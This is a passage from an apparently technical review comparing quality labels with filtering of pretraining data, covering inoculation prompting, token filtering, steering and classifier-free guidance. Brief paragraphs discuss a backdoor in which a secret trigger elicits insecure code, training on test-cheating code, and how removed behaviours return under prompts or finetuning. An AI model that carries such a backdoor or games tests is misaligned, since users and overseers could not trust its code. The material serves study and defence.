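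The instruction about malice prevented the wider hostility, but the model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. An instruction meant to improve the code would therefore have to name the coding fault itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this with cheating in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer, and added instructions to the training prompts, such as a request for code that works only on that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before finetuning, even though every training example was a cheat. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples.

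They also used 24,000 Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and abusive, which is closer to the problem of a mixed corpus. Four of the five instructions they tried during training made the finetuned model less abusive than one trained without an instruction and then asked for polite replies. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than a milder request for a harassing reply. An instruction to write something that would trigger a moderation system didn't work, perhaps because it describes a consequence of abuse rather than the abuse itself.

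It is hard to predict which wording will work. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the bad behaviour before finetuning usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the cheating-code experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, none of the instructions drew out cheating beforehand, yet they still helped. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if..." made the instruction much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to draw out harmful advice often failed, possibly because the models refused. The researchers tried ten rewordings and had more success with a request to play a villainous adviser.

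A developer may not know which examples are bad. Tan and colleagues tested this case with 6,000 insecure programs written in response to messages containing a secret trigger, and 6,000 secure programs written in response to messages without it. They gave every example the same instruction, which described an assistant that is malicious only when the message contains an unusual token. The trigger then lost most of its effect, even though the instruction didn't specify the trigger or which examples were bad. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective, so the developer still had to guess what kind of fault the data contained.

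Like the "bad" token, the instruction leaves the model able to behave badly. Tan and colleagues' protected models still gave rare hostile answers without any special prompt. Other prompts could easily bring the behaviour back, including one that had never appeared in training and only described the model as a writer of code.

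## Is it better to label low-quality text or to remove it?

In theory, labelling low-quality text and removing it give the same result. If the best-scoring tenth of a corpus counts as good, then with unlimited data and a large enough network, a model trained only on that tenth learns the distribution $p(x \mid \text{good})$, and a model trained on the whole corpus with quality labels learns the same distribution for text labelled good.

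The training loss shows where real models can differ. If $q$ is the share of good text, the labelled model minimises

$$L = q\,L_{\text{good}} + (1-q)\,L_{\text{bad}},$$

where $L_{\text{good}}$ and $L_{\text{bad}}$ are the average losses on good and bad text. The filtered model minimises $L_{\text{good}}$ alone. If a network had one set of parameters for text after "good" and a separate set for text after "bad", the two terms wouldn't affect each other, and the first set would simply be the filtered model. Real networks use mostly the same parameters for both, so the bad text changes how the model writes good text. This can help, since a forum answer that saves passwords as plain text still shows how to connect to a database. It can also hurt, because a small network can only learn so much, and here 90% of its training text is of a kind the developer doesn't want.

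The two methods are also equivalent only if they use the same threshold and the same unit of text, which wasn't the case when Korbak and colleagues compared labelling with filtering. Removing single sentences isn't quite the same as labelling them either, because the sentences that follow lose part of their context. To match sentence labels, a filter has to keep bad sentences in the model's context and exclude them only from the loss.

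### One budget, several ways to spend it

Suppose the corpus has 100 billion tokens and the developer has enough compute to train on 100 billion. If the developer keeps only the best tenth, the model must train on the same 10 billion tokens ten times to use all that compute. If the developer labels the text instead, the model can train on the whole corpus once.

| Plan | Training on good text | Passes over good text | Training on bad text |
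|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top 10% | 100 billion tokens | 10 | None |
| Label everything | 10 billion | 1 | 90 billion |
| Label everything, but draw half the training text from the top 10% | 50 billion | 5 | 50 billion |
| Collect a trillion tokens and keep the top 10% | 100 billion | 1 | None |

The filtered model trains on ten times as much good text as the labelled one, but every pass after the first repeats the same text. A stricter threshold makes the repetition worse. Keeping only the top 1% would mean a hundred passes over a billion tokens.

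The third plan needs the labels. Showing the model more good text changes how often each label appears but not which texts follow each label, so the ideal $p(x \mid \text{good})$ stays the same. Without labels, a model trained on this half-and-half mixture would write bad text half the time.

If the developer can get a trillion tokens, the fourth plan avoids repetition. It requires ten times as much scoring, but scoring with a small classifier takes much less compute than training.

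### Cloning only the best records

Offline reinforcement learning has a direct counterpart to filtering, in which one sorts the records by return and clones only the top fraction $\rho$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the theoretical guarantees for this method with those for return conditioning. For return conditioning, the part of the error bound that comes from having limited data grows in proportion to

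$$\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $N$ is the size of the dataset, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the learner can choose from, and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. Cloning the top fraction replaces $N$ with $\rho N$. Keeping the top 10% therefore makes this term larger by a factor of $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.8.

However, the conditioned policy is harder to learn because it must represent good play, bad play and the difference between them. If that makes the logarithm in the formula ten times larger, the advantage of using all the data disappears. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect conditioning to do better when the poor records still contain useful information about how to act in the environment. The formula gives upper limits on the error, so it indicates the direction of the effects but not their size in practice.

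Chen and colleagues compared their Decision Transformer with cloning at several cut-offs. In the table below, the control tasks use simulated robots, and a score of 100 matches an expert. The other rows are Atari games, where 100 matches a professional player.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks, average of eight datasets | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
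| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On the control tasks, cloning the top tenth did as well as conditioning on return. Half of these datasets came from a single mediocre player, and filtering them made little difference. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the score was 42.9 with the top tenth and 43.1 with everything. The other half recorded a player while it was still learning, so they mix clumsy play with much better play, as a mixed corpus does. On the HalfCheetah dataset of this kind, cloning everything scored 4.3, cloning the top tenth scored 40.8, and conditioning on return scored 36.6.

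The Atari results are very different. Each dataset had 500,000 steps, so the top tenth had only 50,000. Cloning everything beat every filter on all four games, because the lost data mattered more than the improved quality. On Breakout and Pong, each stricter filter gave a worse score. Conditioning beat cloning everything on three of the four games, though its Breakout score varied widely between runs.

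Chen and colleagues also point out that finding the best cut-off requires trying the resulting policies in the game. Someone who has to learn from fixed records can't do that, so the best filtering result in each row of the table overstates how well filtering would work for them.

Scarce data doesn't always favour conditioning. In another of their tasks, an agent moves through three rooms and gets a reward at the door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. The records were random walks, about 3% of which succeeded. With 1,000 records, conditioning succeeded 71.8% of the time and cloning only the successes 69.9%, although the filtered set must have had only about 30 records. With 10,000 records, the rates were 94.6% and 95.1%. The failed attempts were random movements, so a model could probably learn little from them beyond what the successes already showed.

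### A comparison on customer-service replies

Sodhi and colleagues made this comparison on text, in experiments with dialogue. Their score was binary, so the filter and the label used the same threshold, and both applied to whole replies. They first trained a model with 82 million parameters on all the human conversations, then had it generate replies for a new dataset. They trained one copy of the model further on only the replies that scored 1, and another on all the replies, each marked with its score. The second copy was then given the label for 1 when it wrote replies. The table shows the percentage of test replies that were close enough in meaning to what the human agent had said.

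| Conversations | Starting model | Filtered, 20% of data | Labelled, 20% of data | Filtered, 80% of data | Labelled, 80% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 27.6 | 28.1 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 32.1 |
| Travel and restaurant bookings | 13.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| Cinema tickets | 44.6 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 46.0 |

With a fifth of the data, labelling beat filtering on all three datasets, by 1.4 points on average. With four fifths, the average lead fell to 0.4 points, and filtering did better on bookings. This fits the theory that labels help most when filtering leaves too little to learn from. With the smaller amount of data, the lead was also largest on bookings, where the starting model's replies succeeded least often and so a filter would remove the most, but three datasets are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that pattern.

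Model size may matter too. On the retail conversations, a model with 355 million parameters scored 33.1 with filtering and 33.4 with labels, which reduced the lead for labels from 1.4 points to 0.3. Labelled training also took 1.24 hours per pass over the data, compared with 0.48 hours for filtered training, because it used all the replies. With the same compute, a developer could make more than twice as many passes over the filtered set.

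Human raters scored how similar each model's replies were to the human reply in 100 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 3. The labelled model scored 2.36 and the filtered model 2.27. Both beat the starting model, and Sodhi and colleagues report statistical tests of those two comparisons, but they don't report a test of the labelled model against the filtered one.

This experiment is weak evidence about pretraining on a mixed corpus. The filtered model had already trained on every human conversation, so it had learned what those conversations were like before any were filtered out. Most of the poor replies also came from the model itself, and a model has less to learn from its own mistakes than from thousands of other writers.

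### Labels on text that has already passed a filter

Fan and colleagues labelled text that had already been filtered to pages scoring at least 3 out of 5. Even so, a model trained with the finer quality score needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3 over nine tests with the finer score, 46.6 with the rounded score and 46.7 with ordinary training.

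The rounded score's failure is largely due to one test, a set of common-sense questions on which that model scored 41.0, compared with 45.1 for ordinary training. The averages on the other eight tests were 47.3 for the rounded score, 46.9 for ordinary training and 47.6 for the finer score. The researchers averaged three training runs for the methods that beat ordinary training but apparently made only one run with the rounded score, so a single bad result could explain much of the difference.

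The labels may also have helped for reasons unrelated to quality. In another run, Fan and colleagues put the same five new tokens, which carried no information, in front of 90% of the documents. The model still averaged 47.1, achieving two thirds of the gain from the finer score. It paid different amounts of attention to these tokens depending on how good the document was, so it had apparently used them to keep track of quality without ever seeing a score. Web addresses did best, at 47.7, and adding the quality score to the address gave no lasting benefit.

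The space for the label was empty during the tests, so the models weren't asked for high-quality text. The tests also measured knowledge and reasoning, not writing. The experiment is therefore evidence that labels can make a model learn faster from the same text, but it doesn't show that the model imitates better writers when asked to.

### When the rest of the corpus is junk

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) ran a controlled experiment to measure how much useless text harms a network's learning and how much of that harm a label can undo. They generated short biographies of invented people, with facts such as each person's birthday, university and employer, then estimated how many bits of this information the network had stored per parameter.

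One eighth of the training text was useful, meaning the model saw each person's facts at least 100 times. The other seven eighths described 100 million people, most of whom appeared at most once. In some runs, a special token marked the start of every useful biography. The table compares the results with training on the useful text alone.

| Training text | Times the model saw each useful fact | Total training | Useful knowledge stored |
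|---|---|---|---|
| Useful text only | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| With junk, no label | 100 | 8 times as long | About 1/20 |
| With junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 8 times as long | About 1/2 |
| With junk, no label | 300 | 24 times as long | About 1/3 |
| With junk, useful text labelled | 300 | 24 times as long | About 1 |

The junk did a lot of damage even though the model was trained on the useful facts just as often, and the label undid most of that damage. This is probably because the token indicates that a fact is likely to appear again, which an unfamiliar name doesn't. The model can learn from the data alone that marked text repeats. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend putting the web address in front of every page, so that the developer doesn't need to know beforehand which sites are worth learning from.

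Removing the junk was still far better than labelling it. The labelled model needed 24 times as much training to store as much knowledge as the model that never saw the junk. But this is the most favourable case for filtering, because the useful and useless biographies used the same sentence patterns and differed only in their facts, so the model could learn nothing useful from the junk that it couldn't learn from the useful text. Repetitive junk did no harm either. When the junk seven eighths of the text described only 1,000 people, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk.

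Poor writing in a real corpus lies somewhere between this junk and the forum's insecure answers. Product serial numbers and garbled pages resemble the junk, but a clumsy explanation of photosynthesis doesn't, because most of its content is true and also appears on other pages.

### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Poor text can also teach a model what to avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up as much as 25% of the total. More 4chan generally made the models more toxic before any detoxification, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards, with the best results at about 10% 4chan.

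The main treatment was steering. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates toxic text from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from it while the model wrote. They measured toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. One was ToxiGen, which has toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and the other came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of unfinished texts that models tend to continue with abuse. The last column of the table shows the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means the treatment did more damage to the model's general ability.

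| Training text | Treatment | ToxiGen | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With toxicity labels as numbers | Prompt with "toxicity: 0" | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| With toxicity labels as sentences | Prompt with "This is a non-toxic post" | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
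| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

With weak steering, the model trained with 4chan data was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it lost less general ability. Li and colleagues' explanation is that when toxicity is rare in the training text, the network may represent it with the same internal features as unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. They found some support for this, since simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity detected toxicity slightly more accurately in a model trained with 4chan data.

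The toxic text helped with direct preference optimization (DPO) as well as steering. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced the ToxiGen score to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one trained with 10% 4chan data. The toxic text helped little with ordinary instruction finetuning, where the scores were 39.3 and 37.6.

The two labelled models did worse than the steered 4chan model, but this isn't a fair test of labels because they apparently trained on the clean text, which has very little toxicity to label. A model trained on 10% 4chan with every post labelled would have been the most informative comparison, but the experiment didn't include one. The result supports keeping some toxic text, as did Maini and colleagues' finding that training on only the safest pages made a model less safe. It doesn't show whether labels are the best way to use that text.

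### Filtering to remove a capability

But the evidence suggests that removal is better when a developer wants the model to be unable to do something. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that know biology but not medicine, which served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They used a classifier to identify medical text, either whole documents or single tokens within them.

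They removed tokens in two ways. One kept the medical tokens as context but left them out of the loss, like the sentence filter described earlier. The other left them out of the loss and replaced them with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. For the largest model, the second method raised the loss on medical text so much that a model trained on unfiltered data could match it with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, matching it took about 1/30 of the compute. The effect grew with model size for both kinds of filtering.

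After being finetuned to answer questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse in other subjects. When answering common health questions in free text, the token-filtered models were correct a tenth as often as an unfiltered model.

Token filtering also did less harm than document filtering to abilities it wasn't meant to remove. When Rathi and Radford compared models with equally poor medical ability, those trained with token filtering were better at biology. A document filter may have to drop a whole biology article because of one paragraph on medical treatment, just as a quality filter can discard clean sentences along with a toxic one.

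Rathi and Radford report that models trained with token filtering to remove medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This differs from the result for toxicity, where the clean model was harder to detoxify.

The two results are compatible because the studies tried to remove different things. Medical answers need facts, and a model that has never seen the facts can't supply them. Abuse needs mostly ordinary words, which are common in clean text. Even the model trained only on clean text scored 41.4 on ToxiGen. Bad writing is usually more like abuse, since removing every muddled argument from the corpus wouldn't stop a model from producing one. Specific faults, such as a broken encryption routine that programmers copy from each other, are more like medical facts, and filtering should work better on them.

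### The ability to write badly

A model trained on labelled text can still write text that the developer doesn't want. The "bad" token makes it do so, and a prompt can too, as a list of email addresses did with Korbak and colleagues' model.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can insert the "good" token and block the "bad" one, but it can't do this once it has published the model's parameters. One proposal is to delete the "bad" token before release so that nobody can use it. This removes one row from the table that turns tokens into numbers, but leaves everything the network learned about bad text in its other parameters. A user with some examples of bad text could probably train a replacement token, since this requires finding only one new row.

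Related evidence gives little reason to trust such a deletion. *RealToxicityPrompts* describes models that had been trained further on selected text to make them less toxic. They produced less toxic text without a prompt but could still produce it in response to one, which led the researchers to ask whether a model can ever fully forget toxic training text. Li and colleagues cite later work which found that such training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic text without removing it, and that further finetuning can unintentionally bring the toxicity back.

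For removing knowledge, Rathi and Radford found that filtering before training was ten times more robust to hostile finetuning than a leading method for making a trained model unlearn. One could test whether deleting the token helps by training a labelled model and a filtered model on the same corpus, deleting the token from the labelled model, and counting the finetuning steps needed to make each write badly. Until someone runs this test, developers should assume that a labelled model with public parameters can still write every kind of text it was trained on.

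Whether to label or remove low-quality text depends on what is wrong with it. A model trained on labeled text can still produce the bad kind when given the "bad" token. This matters little for dull prose, which hardly anyone will want, but developers should remove malware and instructions for making weapons from the training data rather than label them.

### Choosing a method, or using both

Filtering is better when good text is plentiful, when the rest has nothing useful in it, or when the model must not have some ability at all. It is also simpler, because the finished model needs no special token to write well. Labelling is better when good text is too scarce to fill the training budget and the poor text contains facts, vocabulary or working code that the good text lacks. Using several grades of label also lets the developer choose a stricter or looser standard after training, whereas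 changing the standard for filtering means training the model again.

Most corpora contain both kinds of poor text, so combining the methods makes sense. With the 100-billion-token corpus, a developer could throw away the worst half, label the best 10 billion tokens "good" and the remaining 40 billion "fair", and draw half of the training text from each group. The model would train on the good text five times and the fair text 1.25 times. Because it would never train on the worst text, a user who asked for "fair" would get writing that was merely mediocre. StepFun also combined the two methods, though it filtered by quality and labelled by source and subject.

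Developers can also combine the methods by pretraining on the whole labelled corpus and then finetuning on only the best text. In Sodhi and colleagues' experiment, the filtered model similarly learned from all the conversations before it trained on the best replies, but without labels. With enough data, it came close to the labelled model. The final stage needs much less text than pretraining, so the developer can set a stricter threshold or pay people to check each example.

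## Why do models sometimes ignore the label, and what makes them follow it?

Labels only help if the trained model responds to them, and some models barely do. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) compared several models by having them continue the openings of book chapters in either a positive or a negative tone. Raters scored the continuations for positivity from 1 to 5. Keskar and colleagues' model, which had learned tone from star ratings on Amazon reviews, scored 2.86 when prompted for positive text and 2.90 when prompted for negative text. The label made no visible difference, even though the same model can write positive or negative product reviews on demand.

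A model can ignore a label because the label wasn't useful enough in training for the model to learn to rely on it, or because the text already in the context influences the output more than the label does.

### Labels that hardly lower the loss

A network learns to use a label only as far as the label improves its predictions. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, work out how large that improvement can be. Let $C$ be the text so far, $Y$ the next $L$ tokens and $F$ the label. Entropy, written $H$, is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. A model that ignores the label can't get its average loss per token below $H(Y \mid C)/L$, while a model that uses it can reach $H(Y \mid C, F)/L$. The difference is

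$$\frac{H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F)}{L} = \frac{I(Y; F \mid C)}{L},$$

where $I(Y; F \mid C)$ is the information that the label gives about the coming text beyond what the context already gives.

A quality label can reduce the loss only slightly. In the three-writer corpus, where 26% of texts are good, a good-or-bad label carries at most 0.57 nats, or about 0.001 nats per token in a 500-token text. The one-billion-parameter models that Li and colleagues trained had a loss of about 2.6 on ordinary web text, so ignoring the label would raise such a loss by only about 0.04%. For much of training, almost anything else the network could learn would probably reduce the loss more.

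A label on a 20-token sentence can provide up to 0.029 nats of information per token, 25 times as much as the same label on a 500-token document, provided the earlier sentences don't already reveal it. This may partly explain why Korbak and colleagues got better results from labelling sentences than whole documents. Finer grades also carry more information, which would fit Fan and colleagues' finding that putting a rounded score before the text didn't speed up training.

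### Robots that ignored the request

Zhou and Levine measured how much a policy ignores its label on 20 simulated robot tasks, such as moving cubes and solving a button puzzle. They trained the policy to predict each recorded action from the situation and the action's advantage. Then they compared the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the network) for true advantages and for random ones. The two pointed in almost the same direction, so the labels had little influence on what the network learned.

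The policy produces an action by refining random noise in steps. Raising the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile moved the action less than half as far, in squared distance, as drawing new noise did. Requesting higher advantages made practically no difference to the policy's success rate.

A more expressive network didn't solve the problem. Zhou and Levine tried a transformer with more than twice as many parameters. Its actions varied more with the request, but its gradients were still insensitive to the labels and it did no better on the tasks. This is weak evidence about language models, because the transformer had only about 3 million parameters.

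They identify one cause as the records usually containing only one action for each situation, which gives the network few examples of better or worse actions in the same situation. To fix this, they had an unlabelled policy propose seven more actions for each recorded situation, scored all eight, and trained the labelled policy on them. They also split the policy into two networks, one that imitates the records without labels and another that learns only how to correct for the label. Each change made the policy more responsive to the label and more successful, and the two worked best together.

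Forum data already has some of this variety, because many questions have both good and bad answers. An ordinary web page comes in only one version, so a developer would have to generate and score alternatives.

Krause and colleagues instead changed the loss on text. Their model gives each training text one probability under the correct label and another under the wrong one, and Bayes' rule turns these into a guess about which label is correct. The new loss is

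$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the guess gives to the correct label, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A model that ignores its labels gives both the same probability and can do no better than chance on the second term.

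They finetuned a 345-million-parameter model on film reviews and tested it on the same book openings. With the ordinary loss, its texts scored 3.13 for positivity under the positive label and 2.50 under the negative one. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the scores were 3.36 and 2.15, which nearly doubles the gap, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. Each score averages two ratings on each of 50 texts, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

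### How a poor start leads to a poor continuation

Even a model that has learned its labels well can follow the context instead. Castillo and colleagues describe a corpus with two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. If $f$ is the source, a model without labels has to infer it from the text so far:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_f p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}, f)\; p(f \mid \text{context}).$$

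Whoever writes the context therefore controls the second factor. On the forum, experts give secure code 90% of the time and beginners 40%. Suppose an answer opens with a clumsy line that is four times as common among beginners as among experts. The chance that an expert is writing falls from 30% to about 10%, and the chance of secure code falls from 55% to 45%. The clumsy line has made the rest of the answer worse, even though the model is still predicting correctly.

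If the developer supplies $f$, the second factor drops out of the formula, but the first still depends on the context. This is why a list of email addresses could override the "good" label in Korbak and colleagues' experiment.

When a quality label is sometimes wrong, the context has even more influence on what the model writes. Our flawed scorer's flag, for example, multiplies the odds of a good text by 9. Suppose a prompt is so poor that only one in 100 texts beginning with it is good. Among the flagged texts with that beginning, only about one in 12 is good. An ideal model given the flag and this prompt would therefore write a bad text about 11 times out of 12. More training wouldn't change this, because the model's probabilities would already be correct.

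### Amplifying the label

Guidance makes a label count for more at generation time. It replaces the conditioned distribution with

$$p_w(x) \propto p(x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x)^w,$$

where $w$ is the guidance weight. At $w = 0$, the model writes as it would without a label, and $w = 1$ is ordinary conditioning. One doesn't need a separate scorer to calculate this. By Bayes' rule, $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid \text{good})/p(x)$, so a model that can write both with and without the label supplies everything in the formula.

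Suppose two possible next tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 without the label, and 0.4 and 0.6 with it. The label multiplies the first by $2/3$ and the second by $3/2$. At $w = 2$, we apply each factor twice, which gives $0.6 \times 4/9 \approx 0.27$ and $0.4 \times 9/4 = 0.9$. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.23 and 0.77.

Guidance can compensate for a label the network has only half learned. If each factor in the network is the square root of what it should be, $w = 2$ corrects it. Guidance can also help when the scorer makes random errors. With our flawed scorer, raising $w$ from 1 to 2 increases the share of good output from 76% to 97%. But if the scorer always labels a given text the same way, $p(\text{flagged} \mid x)$ is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. Whole-text guidance would then leave the share of good output at 76%.

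Programs apply guidance one token at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole texts. An exact calculation would average $p(\text{good} \mid x)^w$ over all the ways a text could continue after the next token. The token-by-token version averages $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ first and then raises the result to the power $w$. The two agree at $w = 1$ but not in general.

Suppose again that each of the three writers begins with a stock phrase, that the label is exact, and that 80% of A's texts are good, 40% of B's and 10% of C's. Because the label is exact, whole-text guidance has the same effect as ordinary conditioning, and the model opens like A 31% of the time, like B 46% and like C 23%. With token-by-token guidance at $w = 2$, the shares become 54%, 41% and 5%. An ideal model writes only good texts in both cases, but the token-by-token approximation makes it sound like A, the best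 writer, more often.

### Guidance on real text

Krause and colleagues used their small model, which was trained with labels, to guide GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained without them. At each step, the small model estimates how well every possible next token fits the wanted label rather than the opposite one, and the program multiplies the large model's probabilities by this estimate raised to a power above 1. Because the estimate compares the two labels, preferences common to both cancel out, such as the small model's preference for "cinematic", which comes from its training on film reviews.

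On the book openings, GPT-2 XL scored 3.18 for positivity without guidance, 3.65 when guided towards positive text and 1.98 when guided towards negative text. Raters thought only 2% of the positively guided continuations resembled film reviews, compared with 61% of those the small model wrote by itself under the positive label. A guide trained without the added label loss moved the tone further, to 3.85 and 1.85, although its negative text read less like a book.

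On prompts chosen because they might lead to abuse, the same method reduced toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3 without lowering the writing quality. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token instead of 0.060. The system also removed tokens that fitted the label poorly, so the results don't show the effect of the guidance weight alone.

*DExperts* (2021) uses two finetuned models, an "expert" for the wanted kind of text and an "anti-expert" for the unwanted kind, and adds the difference between their predictions to a base model's predictions. This takes 2 to 3 times as long as using the base model alone.

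Guidance can also amplify an ordinary prompt by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, report that this improved several families of language models on question answering, reasoning, code and translation by about as much as doubling the number of parameters. In a test with the assistant GPT4All, people preferred the guided answers 75% of the time. This is good evidence that amplification works on text, but a prompt usually carries much more information about the answer than a quality label does. None of these three projects amplified a quality label that a model had learned in pretraining.

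### When guidance is guaranteed to help

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove a condition under which this kind of reweighting can't do harm. Suppose the policy $\hat\pi$ produced the records, and a new policy chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \hat\pi(a \mid s)\, f(A(s,a)),$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the advantage. If $f$ is bounded, is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises, the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the old one's. In each situation, the reweighting moves probability from actions with lower advantages to those with higher ones. If $f$ meets the condition, so does $f^w$ for any $w \geq 0$, which covers guidance.

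The condition rules out some natural labels, such as "returned 1" in the earlier gambling example. Only the gamble can return 1, but its advantage is lower than the sure action's, so amplifying that label would favour the worse action.

The theorem compares guidance with plain imitation of the records, so it doesn't show that a weight of 3 beats a weight of 1. Frans and colleagues tested this by training policies for simulated mazes and robot tasks. Each label was a situation that the recorded agent reached later. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 increased success from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% on a task in which a robot moves a cube using camera images. In another maze, success fell from 46% to 41%, a difference within the variation between runs. On some tasks, performance fell when the weight was too high, probably because the policy had moved too far from its data.

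They also tried a yes-or-no label for whether an action's advantage was at least zero. Changing the weight still improved results, although in theory it shouldn't matter when $f$ is always 0 or 1. This suggests that the network hadn't learned the label exactly. The proof assumes true advantages and exact sampling, and all the experiments used simulations.

### Why a numerical label needs a contrast

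The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that asks for one particular score. Zhou and Levine analyse a label $y$ that equals the true advantage plus random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. For text, we can put the true score $s(x)$ in place of the advantage. Guidance towards $y$ then gives

$$p_w(x) \propto p(x)\exp\!\left(-\frac{w\,(y - s(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is highest where the score matches the request. A larger $w$ therefore strengthens the penalty that an exact request already puts on better texts.

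They propose contrasting a high label $y_+$ with a low one $y_-$. In the ratio between the two conditioned distributions, the squared scores cancel, leaving

$$p_w(x) \propto p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid y_+)}{p(x \mid y_-)}\right)^{w} \propto p(x)\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,(y_+ - y_-)\,s(x)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is the exponential tilt again, with $\beta = \sigma^2 / (w(y_+ - y_-))$, and it always favours higher scores. The table shows both formulas with $\sigma = 1$, applied to essays whose true scores are equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5.

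| Request | Essays scoring 3 | Essays scoring 4 | Essays scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Label "4" | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| Guidance towards "4" with $w = 4$ | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| "4" contrasted with "3" with $w = 1$ | 9% | 24% | 67% |

The contrast makes 5 the most common essay score, although neither label specified a 5. The developer can therefore use labels that are common in the training data instead of a top score that is rare there.

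Zhou and Levine compared their full method with eight others on 26 simulated tasks. Averaging their reported success rates gives 71% for their method, 62% for the best rival, 51% for Frans and colleagues' guidance with a yes-or-no label, and 49% for plain advantage conditioning. On the button puzzle, plain conditioning succeeded 3% of the time and their method 79%. Their method led in five of the seven groups of tasks. In the other two, it scored 95% on moving a single cube, where a method that optimises the policy against estimated values scored 99%, and 86% on a scene with several objects, where Frans and colleagues' guidance scored 93%.

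Much of the improvement came from training the policy to respond to labels. When Zhou and Levine used the same trained policy with a plain high request, ordinary guidance or the contrast, all three did about equally well on the original 20 tasks. The contrast did clearly better on the other six tasks, where most of the records came from near-expert play and a high request often fell outside the data. A simpler alternative is to draw several actions from a plain imitator and keep the one with the highest estimated value. With enough draws, this slightly beat Zhou and Levine's method on the 20 tasks but not on the six, and it took much more computing.

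### A label the text can't overwrite

In an ordinary language model, a control token and the user's text share one input. Castillo and colleagues redesigned the model so that a separate network, called an encoder, processes the labels. The part that generates text can use the encoder's output at every step, but it sends nothing back, so the text can't change how the encoder represents the labels.

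Each label describes the subject and style of the next segment of roughly 256 tokens. The researchers derived the labels from features inside another language model, which they grouped into 844 units for their larger model of about 3 billion parameters. Each label marks some units as present and others as absent. To make the labels more useful in training, the researchers also spliced together segments from different documents, so that the preceding text was less useful for predicting what came next. In a smaller model of about 400 million parameters, splicing made the strongest labels about 12% more effective without making the text less fluent.

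The smaller model, with 412 million parameters, was compared with an ordinary 399-million-parameter model trained on the same data. Both had to answer questions while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as loans and mortgages. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence, instruction following and fluency. The table shows each method at the strength that scored highest for the concept's presence.

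| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
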